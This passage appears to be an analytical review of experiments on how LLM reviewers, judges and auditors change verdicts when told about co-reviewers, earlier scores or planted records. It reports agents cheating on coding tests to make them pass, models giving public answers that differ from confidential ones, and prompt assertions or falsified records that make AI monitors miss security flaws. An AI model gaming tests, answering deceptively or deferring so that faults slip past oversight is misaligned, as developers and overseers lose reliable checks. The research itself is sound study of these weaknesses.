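Shehata and Li call the collapse "cognitive loafing", meaning that the model skips the lookup and takes the easy answer. The error alone cannot show this, because the wrong ID was in the prompt throughout, so a model that skipped the lookup would give the same answer as one that did it and then deferred to the auditors.

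The models' written reasoning helps to distinguish conformity from loss of effort. A model from another company rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many of the three necessary facts the reasoning cited. With the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.94 without auditors. With two auditors, it averaged 3.40 and adopted the wrong ID in 74% of trials. Even if all of its correct answers were rated 5, the incorrect ones must have averaged about 2.9, well above the rating for citing nothing. So in many trials GPT-5.4 found at least part of the evidence but still gave the auditors' answer, which is conformity, perhaps with some loss of effort as well.

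The method does not always work. On the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.07 without auditors, although it got every answer right. It evidently did the lookup without writing it down, so the ratings cannot show whether it stopped doing the lookup when there were auditors.

### Number and agreement changed together

The change from one auditor to two also introduced an opinion, which the single auditor didn't have. Separating the effect of number from the effect of opinion would require testing groups of two, three and five auditors with no opinion, and a single auditor who endorses the wrong ID. Without those tests, two auditors with no opinion could still have caused some of the damage.

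The results for larger groups make that less likely. If each additional auditor reduced effort, accuracy should keep falling as the group grows. But in five of the six rows for Gemini and GPT-5.4, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and partly recovered in larger groups. This also counts against a simple version of conformity, since five agreeing auditors should be more persuasive than two.

Part of the explanation may be that the groups differed in membership as well as size. Every pair included a copy of the model being tested, while some of the larger groups did not. A fairer comparison uses groups in which all the auditors are the same model. When such a group grew from three to five, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the GAIA texts fell from 0.53 to 0.43 with Claude auditors and from 0.73 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4 auditors, but rose from 0.70 to 0.77 with Gemini auditors. On the SWE-bench texts, it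 rose from 0.35 to 0.47 with Claude auditors and from 0.40 to 0.48 with Gemini auditors. These changes show no consistent effect of group size, and because each figure is based on 100 texts, changes this large could be due to chance.

The order of the names mattered more. With the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 got 37% right when the prompt listed Claude before GPT-5.4 as an auditor, and 61% when it listed GPT-5.4 first. Experiments that vary the number of co-reviewers therefore need to ensure that the reviewers' names and order don't vary systematically with that number.

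Shehata and Li also propose a law for how accuracy declines:

S = S₀ · e^(−(H/γ) · L)

Here S is the chance that the model keeps its own conclusion, S₀ is that chance without auditors, H is the difficulty of the task and γ is the model's resilience. L is the total social load, to which each auditor adds an amount that depends on its place in the list, its authority and whether it belongs to the same model family as the model being tested. The form is exponential because Shehata and Li assume that each small increase in load removes a fixed proportion of the remaining independence. They chose it as the simplest form that met their requirements, and did not fit the curve to the results or estimate its parameters.

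The law also has no term for what the auditors think, so it is hard to reconcile with the data. With the SWE-bench texts, one auditor reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.97. If a second auditor had the same effect, accuracy should fall to about 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, but it fell to 0.23. The drop makes sense only if a stated agreement adds far more pressure than another name on the list does, as the view about verdicts predicts.

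### The GPT-5.4 exception

With conversations from Multi-Challenge as the background, adding one auditor with no opinion cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25. Adding a second auditor and a stated consensus lowered it by only another 16 points, so most of the drop came from the first auditor's presence. Accuracy fell sharply whichever model was the auditor, to 0.10 with Claude, 0.27 with Gemini and 0.37 with another GPT-5.4.

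GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of these trials. In about two thirds of them it gave neither the right ID nor the wrong one. Shehata and Li describe this as disengagement from the task, and note that the judge model classified GPT-5.4 as ignoring the suggested answer in 85% of trials with a Claude auditor. But the figure was already 95% without any auditor, when nearly every answer was right, so that classification can't explain the fall in accuracy.

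GPT-5.4 may have left the lookup to the auditor, which would be a real case of responsibility spreading. But the other two backgrounds involved the same kind of lookup, and there a single auditor lowered its score by at most four points. The extra sentence may instead have changed how the model interpreted the task. The background was a conversation with a user, so after reading about an auditor, the model might have continued the conversation or commented on the arrangement instead of looking up an ID. It might also have done the lookup but failed to state the result, which would count as an error.

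Reading the transcripts would help decide between these explanations, as would running two more conditions. If a sentence about an irrelevant third party had the same effect, the cause would be distraction. If telling GPT-5.4 that it alone is responsible for mistakes restored its accuracy, diffusion of responsibility would be the better explanation.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in the one-auditor averages. Gemini's accuracy on Multi-Challenge was 0.87 without an auditor and 0.83 on average with one. It was 0.95 when the auditor was GPT-5.4, but 0.78 when it was Claude and 0.76 when it was another Gemini. None of these auditors had expressed an opinion, so the identity of a silent auditor can apparently matter.

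Even apart from these exceptions, the experiment does not directly test how reviewers behave. The model was solving a problem that others would audit, so it was in the coder's position, not the reviewer's. Every preliminary guess was also wrong, so the experiment has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate.

### Telling a reviewer that the code is sound

When models do act as reviewers, a stated verdict can have a very large effect. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 247 files with a known security flaw and 250 files in which developers had fixed such a flaw. The models had to say whether each file was vulnerable. One prompt was neutral, and another said that the code was free of the specific type of flaw in question.

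That assertion reduced the models' flagging rate on flawed files by 16 to 93 percentage points. Mitropoulos and colleagues also checked by hand whether each flag on a flawed file identified the actual flaw or something else.

| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, told bug-free | Actual flaw found, neutral | Actual flaw found, told bug-free | Repaired files flagged, neutral |
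|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 4% | 31% | 3% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 9% | 20% | 5% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 54% | 33% | 29% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 79% | 41% | 37% | 93% |

The other columns should be read in light of the last one. Under the neutral prompt, these models flagged repaired files almost as often as flawed ones (d′ between about 0 and 0.2). They could barely tell the two apart to begin with, so that ability could not fall much. When told that the files were sound, DeepSeek V3 flagged 43 percentage points fewer of the flawed files, but the share of actual flaws it identified fell by only about 4 points. Most of the flags it dropped had misidentified the problem. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none, and the share of actual flaws it identified fell by 28 points.

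The most likely explanation is that the assertion raised the models' threshold for reporting a flaw. Confirming this would require the false-alarm rate on repaired files under the same assertion, but the published rates for those files cover only neutral prompts and prompts that suggested a flaw. The assertion also came from whoever wrote the prompt and didn't mention another reviewer, so a model might treat it as an instruction about what to report rather than as a colleague's opinion.

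A milder hint that the code was secure cut the share of flawed files that Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged from 68% to 15%, and the share that GPT-4o-mini flagged from 97% to 74%. The other two models' rates changed by less than two percentage points.

### Earlier scores and labels

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether showing a model an earlier score shifts its new score towards the earlier one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history. Another described the text as a revision, and a third also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark.

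Across 192,000 calls, seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when they saw the full history than when they saw none. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average score dropped by 0.71 points and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 dropped by 0.41 points, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. The effect was weakest in code review, where scores dropped by about 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to models that review code.

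In another experiment, on real data, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that an older model had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 48 of them when it had no history and about the same number, 51, when the prompt said only that the item was a revision. When the prompt also showed the older model's wrong label, it corrected 25, about half as many.

This experiment comes closer than the other judging experiments to comparing a presence cue with a verdict cue, but the comparison is imperfect. The version with the label also changed the rest of the history in the prompt, so the label may not have caused the whole drop. And the fact that an item is a revision implies an earlier assessment, but not that anyone else is checking it now.

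Verdicts attributed to earlier readers, rather than to other AI judges, can also influence a model. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, asked three models to choose the funnier of two texts or the more helpful of two answers. These models return a choice with probabilities and write no explanation. Each prompt included a statement that 80% of earlier readers preferred one text and 20% the other. Swapping the two figures shifted the probabilities by 4 to 28 percentage points, even though the instructions were to judge only the texts.

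### A record that vouches for a document

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. Their judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some conditions they also saw a line from an official-looking record of which standards were still in force.

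Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so for 24 wrong answers it listed the replaced document as still in force. A careful reader could usually tell from the two summaries that the document had been replaced. For comparison, they used 48 sound answers, each citing an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. The record was right for these. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many of the 24 replaced citations the judge caught, and the second is how many of the 48 sound ones it wrongly flagged as replaced.

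| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Same as "in force", labelled an unverified note | Same as "in force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 and 6 | 1 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 18 and 4 | 22 and 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 and 8 | 9 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 24 and 10 | 23 and 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 and 9 | 9 and 4 | 11 and 5 | 17 and 9 | 17 and 7 |
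| Gemma 4 26B | 13 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 5 and 1 |

All four judges caught fewer replaced citations when the record included favorable verdicts on them, and they also raised fewer false alarms. In signal-detection terms, this is mainly a higher threshold (c) rather than lower sensitivity (d′). With the usual correction for zero counts, GPT-5.5's c rises from about −0.3 to 1.3, while its d′ falls from about 2.5 to 2.0. Gemini's c rises from about −0.2 to 1.9, but its d′ also falls from about 2.7 to 0.8. The d′ values are rough because neither judge raised any false alarms with the record present. Even so, Gemini's result is hard to explain by caution alone, and the model seems to have stopped using much of the evidence in the texts.

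Warning the judges that the record might have gaps restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. It also brought back false alarms, although the record was right about every sound citation. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges went back to relying on the texts rather than weighing them against the record. For Gemma, the warning restored only 5 of the 13 lost catches.

Warnings were also unreliable in the experiments on earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a planted wrong label made GPT-4.1 less accurate at sorting marketing messages, and that telling it to disregard any history removed this loss. When GPT-4.1 graded a summary, the same warning did not reduce the effect of an earlier score. Withholding the verdict is therefore safer than asking a reviewer to ignore it.

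Shah and colleagues also found that the judges passed nearly all of the missed citations without comment. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the judges a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 replaced citations, while the other three judges did so for at most three each. Gemini may have already noticed many of these conflicts and deferred to the record because it had no suitable way to object, or the new option may have prompted it to look for them. If the first explanation is right, letting reviewers report disagreement with an earlier check would reveal some errors that go unreported when they can only approve or flag.

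### Silent peers in coding teams

The other comparison between presence and opinion comes from an experiment on cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each of the three agents had to write a short function that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer that test expected. An honest agent would leave the test failing and say why, which amounts to flagging a defect in the tests.

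Across seven models, 66% of agents cheated when the scripted member announced that it had cheated, 56% when it announced that it had reported the faulty test, and 63% when it said nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted most strongly, with rates of 98%, 45% and 78% respectively. The averages understate how much some agents reacted, because several models almost always or never cheated whatever the scripted member said.

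In an earlier study, Ozer had given the same models similar tasks to do alone. DeepSeek cheated in 77.5% of cases when alone and 78.3% with a silent peer. Kimi K3's rates were 75.0% and 83.3%. Ozer and colleagues conclude that being in a team changed little when the peer said nothing.

That comparison is weaker than the one between the three kinds of peer because it was exploratory, it spans two studies, and the later study put slightly milder pressure on the agents. The silent condition had 60 agents per model, which may be too few to detect a change of several percentage points. Kimi's eight-point rise might be chance or a modest effect of the peer's presence. The silent peer also had its own task, so the agents had no reason to expect it to catch their mistakes.

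In the same experiment, expecting a human audit may have slightly reduced cheating. Half of the teams read that a human auditor would review their chat. Their members cheated less than those on the other teams with all three kinds of peer: 61% against 64% with a silent peer, 52% against 59% with an honest one and 62% against 70% with one that cheated. The auditor was to read only the chat, not the code, and this comparison was also exploratory. Still, agents may behave differently when they expect someone to watch them than when they only have peers.

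### When silence works as a verdict

Telling a reviewer that others have already checked a change suggests that it passed, and the standards experiment shows that even a slight hint of this kind can influence judges. They caught far fewer replaced citations when the record read only "no replacement recorded" than when they had the texts alone, even though that entry was not false and did not state that the document was in force.

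A developer who hides the other reviewers' comments but shows that two have finished may therefore still be revealing a verdict. The single auditor in Shehata and Li's study had not yet looked at the answer, which may be one reason the auditor usually had so little effect.

In the safety panels described earlier, silent peers made some reviewers flag more. The idea that mere presence has no effect would not explain this, and neither would the idea that reviewers take silence for approval, since that should push them towards approving.

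## The view that mentioning others makes models flag more

Developers seldom ask several reviewers to check something trivial. Mentioning other reviewers may therefore suggest that an item is disputed or that a mistake would be serious, and either would be a reason to flag it on less evidence. On this view, the mention lowers the model's threshold for flagging but doesn't change how well it tells faulty items from sound ones. Diffusion of responsibility would instead raise the threshold.

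The main evidence is an experiment in which six fairly small models judged whether content was harmful. They flagged many more harmless items after reading that six other reviewers had abstained. This experiment is closer to the full comparison than those on coding teams or auditors, because the models were acting as reviewers, the items had known labels, and the other reviewers gave no verdict. However, the models were also answering for a second time, which may have caused some or all of the change.

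### Six silent peers

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models date from about 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They judged 200 items from each of six datasets, including requests to a chatbot, a chatbot's replies and descriptions of everyday actions. Some harmless items resembled harmful ones. For example, a harmless item asked how to kill a Python process, and a harmful one asked how to kill a person.

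Each model judged an item alone, then read a message about other people's answers and judged the item again. In the control condition, the message listed six reviewers, each with the entry "no comment / abstains". In the main condition, it listed six named people who all gave the wrong answer, calling harmless items unsafe and harmful items safe. These peers existed only in the prompt, and the six models never saw one another's answers. Hu and Qu also combined the models' verdicts into a panel that flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

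| | Alone | Six silent peers | Six peers giving the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, average reviewer | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate, panel | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Harmful items missed, average reviewer | not reported | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Harmful items missed, panel | not reported | 6.3% | 7.7% |

Hu and Qu were mainly interested in the effect of the wrong answers, so they used the silent peers as a baseline. The comparison between the first two columns is more relevant to whether presence matters. The average reviewer's false-alarm rate rose by 20 points, and the panel's doubled, although nobody had expressed an opinion about the content.

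### Threshold or discrimination

With silent peers, the average reviewer had a hit rate of 91.8% and a false-alarm rate of 56.5%. That gives a d′ of about 1.23 and a c of about −0.78, a very low threshold for flagging. Hu and Qu do not report the hit rate for reviewers working alone, so the same figures cannot be calculated for them.

The missing number could support either interpretation. If the models caught about 81% of harmful items when alone, then, as the view predicts, d′ was the same in both conditions and only the threshold fell, from a c of about −0.27. If they already caught 92% when alone, d′ fell from about 1.74 to 1.23, and mentioning the silent peers added false alarms without helping the models catch more harmful items.

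The wrong-answer column can't provide a valid d′ because its two error rates reflect opposite messages from the peers. Its false alarms come from items that the peers called unsafe, and its misses come from items that the peers called safe.

The models also behaved very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. On the three datasets with results for each model, OLMo-2-7B flagged every item when its peers were silent, and gemma-2-9B flagged 99%, although only about half of the items were harmful. When a model flags nearly everything, its verdicts can't show whether it still distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones. Gemma's average harm rating for harmless items, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 0.6 when it reviewed alone to 7.6 with silent peers. If its false-alarm rate rose by 80 points, that increase would by itself account for 13 of the 20 points in the average.

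In a separate test on two datasets, Hu and Qu counted how often silent peers made a model flag a harmless item that it had first called safe. The rate was 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 100% for both gemma and Mistral-7B. But another of their experiments implies that, with silent peers, Mistral flagged only 22% of harmless items on one of these datasets and 35% on the other, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% rate. The evidence for a very large effect is therefore stronger for gemma than for Mistral.

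### Presence or a second question

The reviewers in the silent-peer condition knew about the peers, but they also had to answer the same question again. A model might take the repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If it had correctly called a harmless item safe, it could change its answer only by flagging the item. The experiment had no condition that repeated the question without mentioning anyone, so it can't separate the effect of mentioning peers from the effect of asking again.

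More recent models seem to change little when someone merely asks again. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models play an auditor who estimates figures in a company's accounts, such as the amount it will lose to unpaid debts. The study tested twelve settings, each a model with a particular amount of reasoning. After the first estimate, a neutral message asked the model to confirm or revise it. The average estimate barely moved in ten settings, including all those with GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models. The exceptions were the two settings of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model closer in size to those that Hu and Qu tested. Repeating the question may therefore explain more of the change in Hu and Qu's models than it would in a leading model.

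A second question can have a larger effect if it suggests doubt. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models judge content, mostly for whether it was unsafe or toxic. Three tests that added no new information, such as repeating the query, changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. One expression of mild doubt changed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers had chosen difficult items, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary content.

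The wording about the peers could also have suggested doubt. The message opened with a statement that other people had shared their initial answers, but then listed six reviewers who had given none. A reviewer might infer that those six had found the case too difficult or sensitive to judge. This makes the silent peers a less clean test of the effect of others' presence, and they might even act as a weak cue to flag.

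### Newer models and the same message

Hu and Qu repeated the experiment with four proprietary OpenAI models on three of the datasets. They used about 40 harmless items per dataset and counted how often a model flagged an item it had first called safe.

| Model | Six silent peers | Six peers saying "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | under 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 10% | 78–95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | under 10% | 8–20% |
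| GPT-5.4 mini | under 10% | 12–58% |

The rise in the six open-weight models' average false-alarm rate implies that they changed at least 32% of their "safe" verdicts on harmless items when peers were present but silent. The OpenAI models changed a much smaller share, which is evidence against the view that presence alone greatly increases flagging. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of them, kept nearly all of its verdicts when the peers were silent and changed every one when they disagreed. This is close to what we would expect if only the peers' verdicts mattered.

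A rate just under 10% would still matter to a team whose reviewers mostly see sound work. The samples were too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Hu and Qu give no results for harmful items with silent peers. None of the four models was a leading one in late 2026, so this test does not show how current reviewers would react.

### Pushes towards flagging and towards "safe"

If models treat any social cue as a reason for caution, they should adopt a verdict of "unsafe" more readily than one of "safe". Hu and Qu tested this by recording each model's verdict when its peers were silent, then having six peers assert the opposite. The models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The next table gives the results by model. Its last column comes from a condition in which one senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, though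 the model had flagged it when alone.

| Reviewer | Items flagged with silent peers | Adopted "unsafe" from peers | Adopted "safe" from peers | Adopted "safe" from senior reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 100% | 18% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| gemma-2-9B | 99% | 100% (24 cases) | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
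| OLMo-2-7B | 100% | no cases | 0% | 0% |

Part of the asymmetry comes from the two models that flagged nearly everything when their peers were silent. They supplied almost half of the cases in which peers pushed towards "safe", and never switched. Without them, those pushes would have succeeded about 30% of the time, still far below the 75% for pushes towards flagging. But of the four remaining models, only Llama and Mistral had a large gap between the two rates. Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost any answer its peers gave, and Qwen2.5-32B resisted pushes in both directions.

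The reluctance to accept "safe" also depended on who said it. Llama rarely accepted it from six peers but usually did from one senior reviewer. A general bias towards caution would not explain that difference.

The answer format is another possible cause. In the published prompt, option (A) was to flag the item and option (B) was not to. A small model that tends to pick the first option when a prompt confuses it would appear to favour flagging. Swapping the letters on half the items would show how much this matters.

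Some of the models may also have copied the peers' answer without reassessing the content. When six peers called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" unsafe, all six models flagged it, though Llama still rated the question's harm at 0 out of 10. Across the six models, wrong peers overturned 86% of "safe" verdicts on items that the model had rated 0 for harm, and 65% on items that it had rated higher. If the peers had only made the models slightly more cautious, borderline items should have changed more often, but differences between the models could also have produced the gap between the two rates.

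In other experiments, some current models lean towards caution. In Wang's audit task, a colleague said the estimated loss was too high or too low but gave no evidence. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never lowered their estimates in response, but sometimes raised them, which is the cautious direction for an auditor. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 both raised and lowered theirs. The upward changes mostly stopped at the figure the audit team had expected, which was in the prompt from the start, so the models may simply have returned to that figure when challenged.

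The direction of the effect can even reverse with the form of the answer. In *Jagged Judges*, pressure changed more yes-or-no verdicts to the restrictive answer, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", than away from it. When the same models rated the same items from 1 to 5, most changes went the other way. Both results are shares of all changes, so they depend partly on how many verdicts started on each side. Still, a reviewer that becomes stricter when it must approve or reject may not become stricter when it gives a score.

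Both experiments stated a disagreement, so they test verdict cues. They help explain which way a model moves once it has a reason to reconsider, but not whether the mere existence of co-reviewers is such a reason.

### What happens to a majority vote

Majority voting removes a mistake if most of the panel avoids it. The six reviewers in Hu and Qu's study had an average false-alarm rate of 36.4% when they worked alone, and the panel's rate was 21.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have wrongly flagged only 8.6% of harmless items, but some items misled several models at once.

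With silent peers, the panel still did better than its average member, but its false-alarm rate of 43.0% was higher than that of a single reviewer working alone. Telling every member of such a panel about the others could add more false alarms than voting removes. The panel missed 6.3% of harmful items, but without a figure for a panel whose members weren't told about each other, it is unclear whether the extra false alarms came with fewer misses.

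When the peers wrongly called harmless items unsafe, the panel flagged all of them in all six datasets. A panel can do this even if one reviewer doesn't flag everything. If five reviewers flag every harmless item and the sixth flags a quarter of them, the average false-alarm rate is 87.5%, but the majority vote still flags every harmless item. Adding models from different developers does not help if most of them respond to the shared message in the same way. Averaged over every possible panel of three, the false-alarm rate was still at least 99.6% in each dataset.

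Hu and Qu tried to reverse the change in Qwen2.5-7B by adding another prompt. Telling the model to think independently restored 44% of the verdicts that had shifted, while telling it that it was accountable restored 28%. Which instruction restored more verdicts varied with the dataset and the direction in which the verdicts had been pushed. If a reduced sense of responsibility had caused the shift, the reminder of accountability should have worked especially well, but it did not.

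### Visible challenges on a forum

An experiment in *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) might seem to test more broadly how models react to the presence of others. Each model played the author of a forum post to which another user had objected, and could reply or decline to respond. The researchers described the objection as either visible to other commenters or hidden, and compared how often the models declined in each case.

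| Model | Visible | Hidden | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in a coding tool | 51.3% | 20.0% | +31.3 |
| Codex | 17.2% | 6.8% | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, accessed directly | 40.5% | 35.4% | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 2.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 0.0% | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.2% | 7.1% | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 32.4% | −8.7 |
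| gpt-oss-20B | 23.6% | 65.9% | −42.3 |

The closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the parameters, all declined more often when the objection was visible. The open-weight models declined less often or about as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the closed models to back off when a user disputes what they have written, but did not test this.

The experiment did not vary the audience, because neither prompt mentioned other commenters. In the visible condition, the model could read the objection. In the hidden condition, it was told only that someone had replied, and it had to respond to whatever the reply might have been. The visible prompt also gave the model the option not to respond, while the hidden prompt asked it to write a response. That difference alone could make a model that follows instructions closely decline more often when the objection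 is visible.

An earlier experiment from the same group supports this reading of "visible". *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also defined a hidden objection as one whose text the model could not see. GPT-5.4 used phrases that typically concede or clarify a point in 40.9% of its replies when it could read the objection, and in 7.8% when it could not. When it saw a harmless comment of the same length instead, the figure was 7.3%. The model was therefore responding to what the objection said, and the effect had the same direction in all four models tested, open and closed.

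Even a real audience would differ from a co-reviewer. An audience sees what the reviewer says, which can make an unpopular answer risky, whereas a co-reviewer may catch what the reviewer misses, even if it never sees the reviewer's verdict. A model could respond strongly to one and ignore the other. Declining to answer a critic also differs from approving faulty work.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) varied the audience by asking ten models for both a public and a confidential answer in each two-sided discussion of a decision, such as whether to promote an employee. The two answers supported different decisions in about 3% of cases in the ordinary version, and in 40% when the prompt gave the model a reason to stay on good terms with the other participant, such as a debt to a sponsor. An audience therefore made little difference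 unless it had some power over the model, and prompts about co-reviewers usually give them no such power.

The models again differed greatly. When agreement was advantageous, the two answers diverged in 9% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and in more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The split between open and closed models did not reappear. Among the open-weight models, the answers diverged in 53% to 83% of cases for GLM-5 and in 12% to 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. In the forum experiment, the open models were also much smaller than the closed ones, and the same Claude model showed a difference of 31 points in a coding tool and 5 when accessed directly. Whether a model is open-weight is therefore a poor guide to how it will react to other people or agents.

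Mentioning co-reviewers is therefore unlikely to affect all models in the same direction, and an average over models could hide large effects in opposite directions. A developer deciding whether to mention co-reviewers has to test the particular model in the tool and answer format it will use.

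## The view that checking less can be the right response

A reviewer that flags less when others are also checking may be using good judgement. Suppose it suspects a fault in a line of code but isn't sure. A mistaken flag would waste a developer's time however many reviewers there are. Staying silent could let a real fault through if nobody else will read the line, but if three capable colleagues will read it too, one of them will probably catch the fault.

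The argument for checking less works only if the reviewer has a good idea of what the others will do, and if an unnecessary flag or check has a downside. Experiments show that some language models do check less when checking is no longer worthwhile. But in the clearest of these experiments, the prompt stated the downsides, and the models that checked less harmed their team by doing so.

### When a flag is worth its cost

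Let F be the cost of a flag, such as the time a developer spends looking into it, and L the loss from a defect that nobody catches. There are n co-reviewers, each of whom independently catches a real defect with probability q, and one flag from anyone is enough to stop it. If the reviewer puts the probability of a defect at p, its own flag prevents a loss only when the defect is real and all n co-reviewers miss it. The probability of that is p(1 − q)^n, so the flag is worth raising when

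p · L · (1 − q)^n > F, or equivalently p > F / [L(1 − q)^n]

The table uses F = 1, L = 20 and q = 0.6. Its last three rows apply the rule to a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, as in the login-token example, when one item in ten is defective. The value of a check is the average saving per item compared with approving everything unread, before counting the effort of checking.

| Co-reviewers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
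|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all of them miss a defect | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| Probability of a defect needed to flag | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Reviewer's hit rate | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Value of a check | 1.40 | 0.38 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |

With a fourth co-reviewer, the required probability would rise above 1, so a reviewer should not flag even a defect it is certain of. This odd result comes partly from penalizing correct flags as well as mistaken ones. If only mistaken flags carried a penalty, a reviewer with four co-reviewers should flag anything it thinks is more than 66% likely to be faulty.

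A reviewer that follows the rule raises its threshold and keeps the same d′. Diffusion of responsibility predicts that pattern too, so we can't distinguish good judgement from neglect from error rates alone. But the two should respond differently to changes in the circumstances. A reviewer following the rule would relax more if its co-reviewers were more reliable, less if a missed defect would be disastrous, and not at all if the others were checking only the spelling.

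Even a fall in d′ can be the right response. If opening the files and running the tests costs 0.5 per item, the reviewer in the table should check carefully when alone and approve everything without reading it when it has one co-reviewer. In the second case, its verdicts would contain no information about the code, but checking would have cost more than it saved.

### When every reviewer counts on the others

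The rule treats q as fixed, but the co-reviewers may be following the same rule. Suppose four reviewers work on the same change, and each assumes the other three will catch 60% of defects. Each therefore flags only what it thinks is at least 78% likely to be faulty, so it catches 11% of defects. Together the four miss 62% of defects, whereas a single reviewer that knew it was alone would miss 10%.

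Reviewers that correctly anticipated one another would do better, because each would expect the others to flag less and would reduce its own flagging by a smaller amount. In this example, each would flag items that are at least 34% likely to be faulty and catch about 47% of defects. The four together would miss about 8%, which is hardly better than one reviewer alone. But they would raise about 33 flags per 100 items instead of 40, and the average loss per item, counting both flags and missed defects, would fall from 0.60 to 0.49. So each reviewer can be right to flag less, and the developer can benefit, as long as the reviewers know how the others will behave. Telling them that three other agents will check the change doesn't give them that information.

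The rule also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may miss the same defects. In that case, a defect that is hard for one reviewer to spot is probably hard for the others too, and their average hit rate overstates their chance of catching it. If each of three co-reviewers had only a 20% chance of catching a particular defect, the reviewer should flag it at a probability of about 10%, not 78%. So relying on co-reviewers is riskiest for subtle defects, which are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to be unsure about.

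### The volunteer's dilemma

The reviewers discussed so far weigh the developer's costs, but Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a group in which each member weighs only its own. In this game, every member receives a benefit B if at least one of them acts, and each member that acts incurs a cost C, which is smaller than B. Someone alone should therefore act, but each member of a group would prefer to leave the job to another. If they all do so, nobody receives B. Diekmann linked this outcome to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latane had described.

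If the members are alike and can't coordinate, the standard solution is for each to act with a certain probability, set so that nobody gains by changing it. Acting and not acting must then pay the same on average. Let N be the number of members, this time counting everyone, and let x be the probability that a member does not act. Acting pays B − C. Not acting pays B unless all N − 1 others also fail to act, which makes it worth B(1 − x^(N−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives x^(N−1) = C/B. The probability that nobody acts is x^N, or

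(C/B)^(N/(N−1))

If C is a tenth of B, each member of a pair acts with probability 0.90, and the chance that neither does is 0.01. In a group of five, each acts with probability 0.44, and the chance that nobody does is 0.056. As the group grows, that chance approaches 0.1. Larger groups are therefore more likely to fail, even though any one member could do the job. A member is no better off for having others in the group, since it can expect B − C, the same as it would get by always acting.

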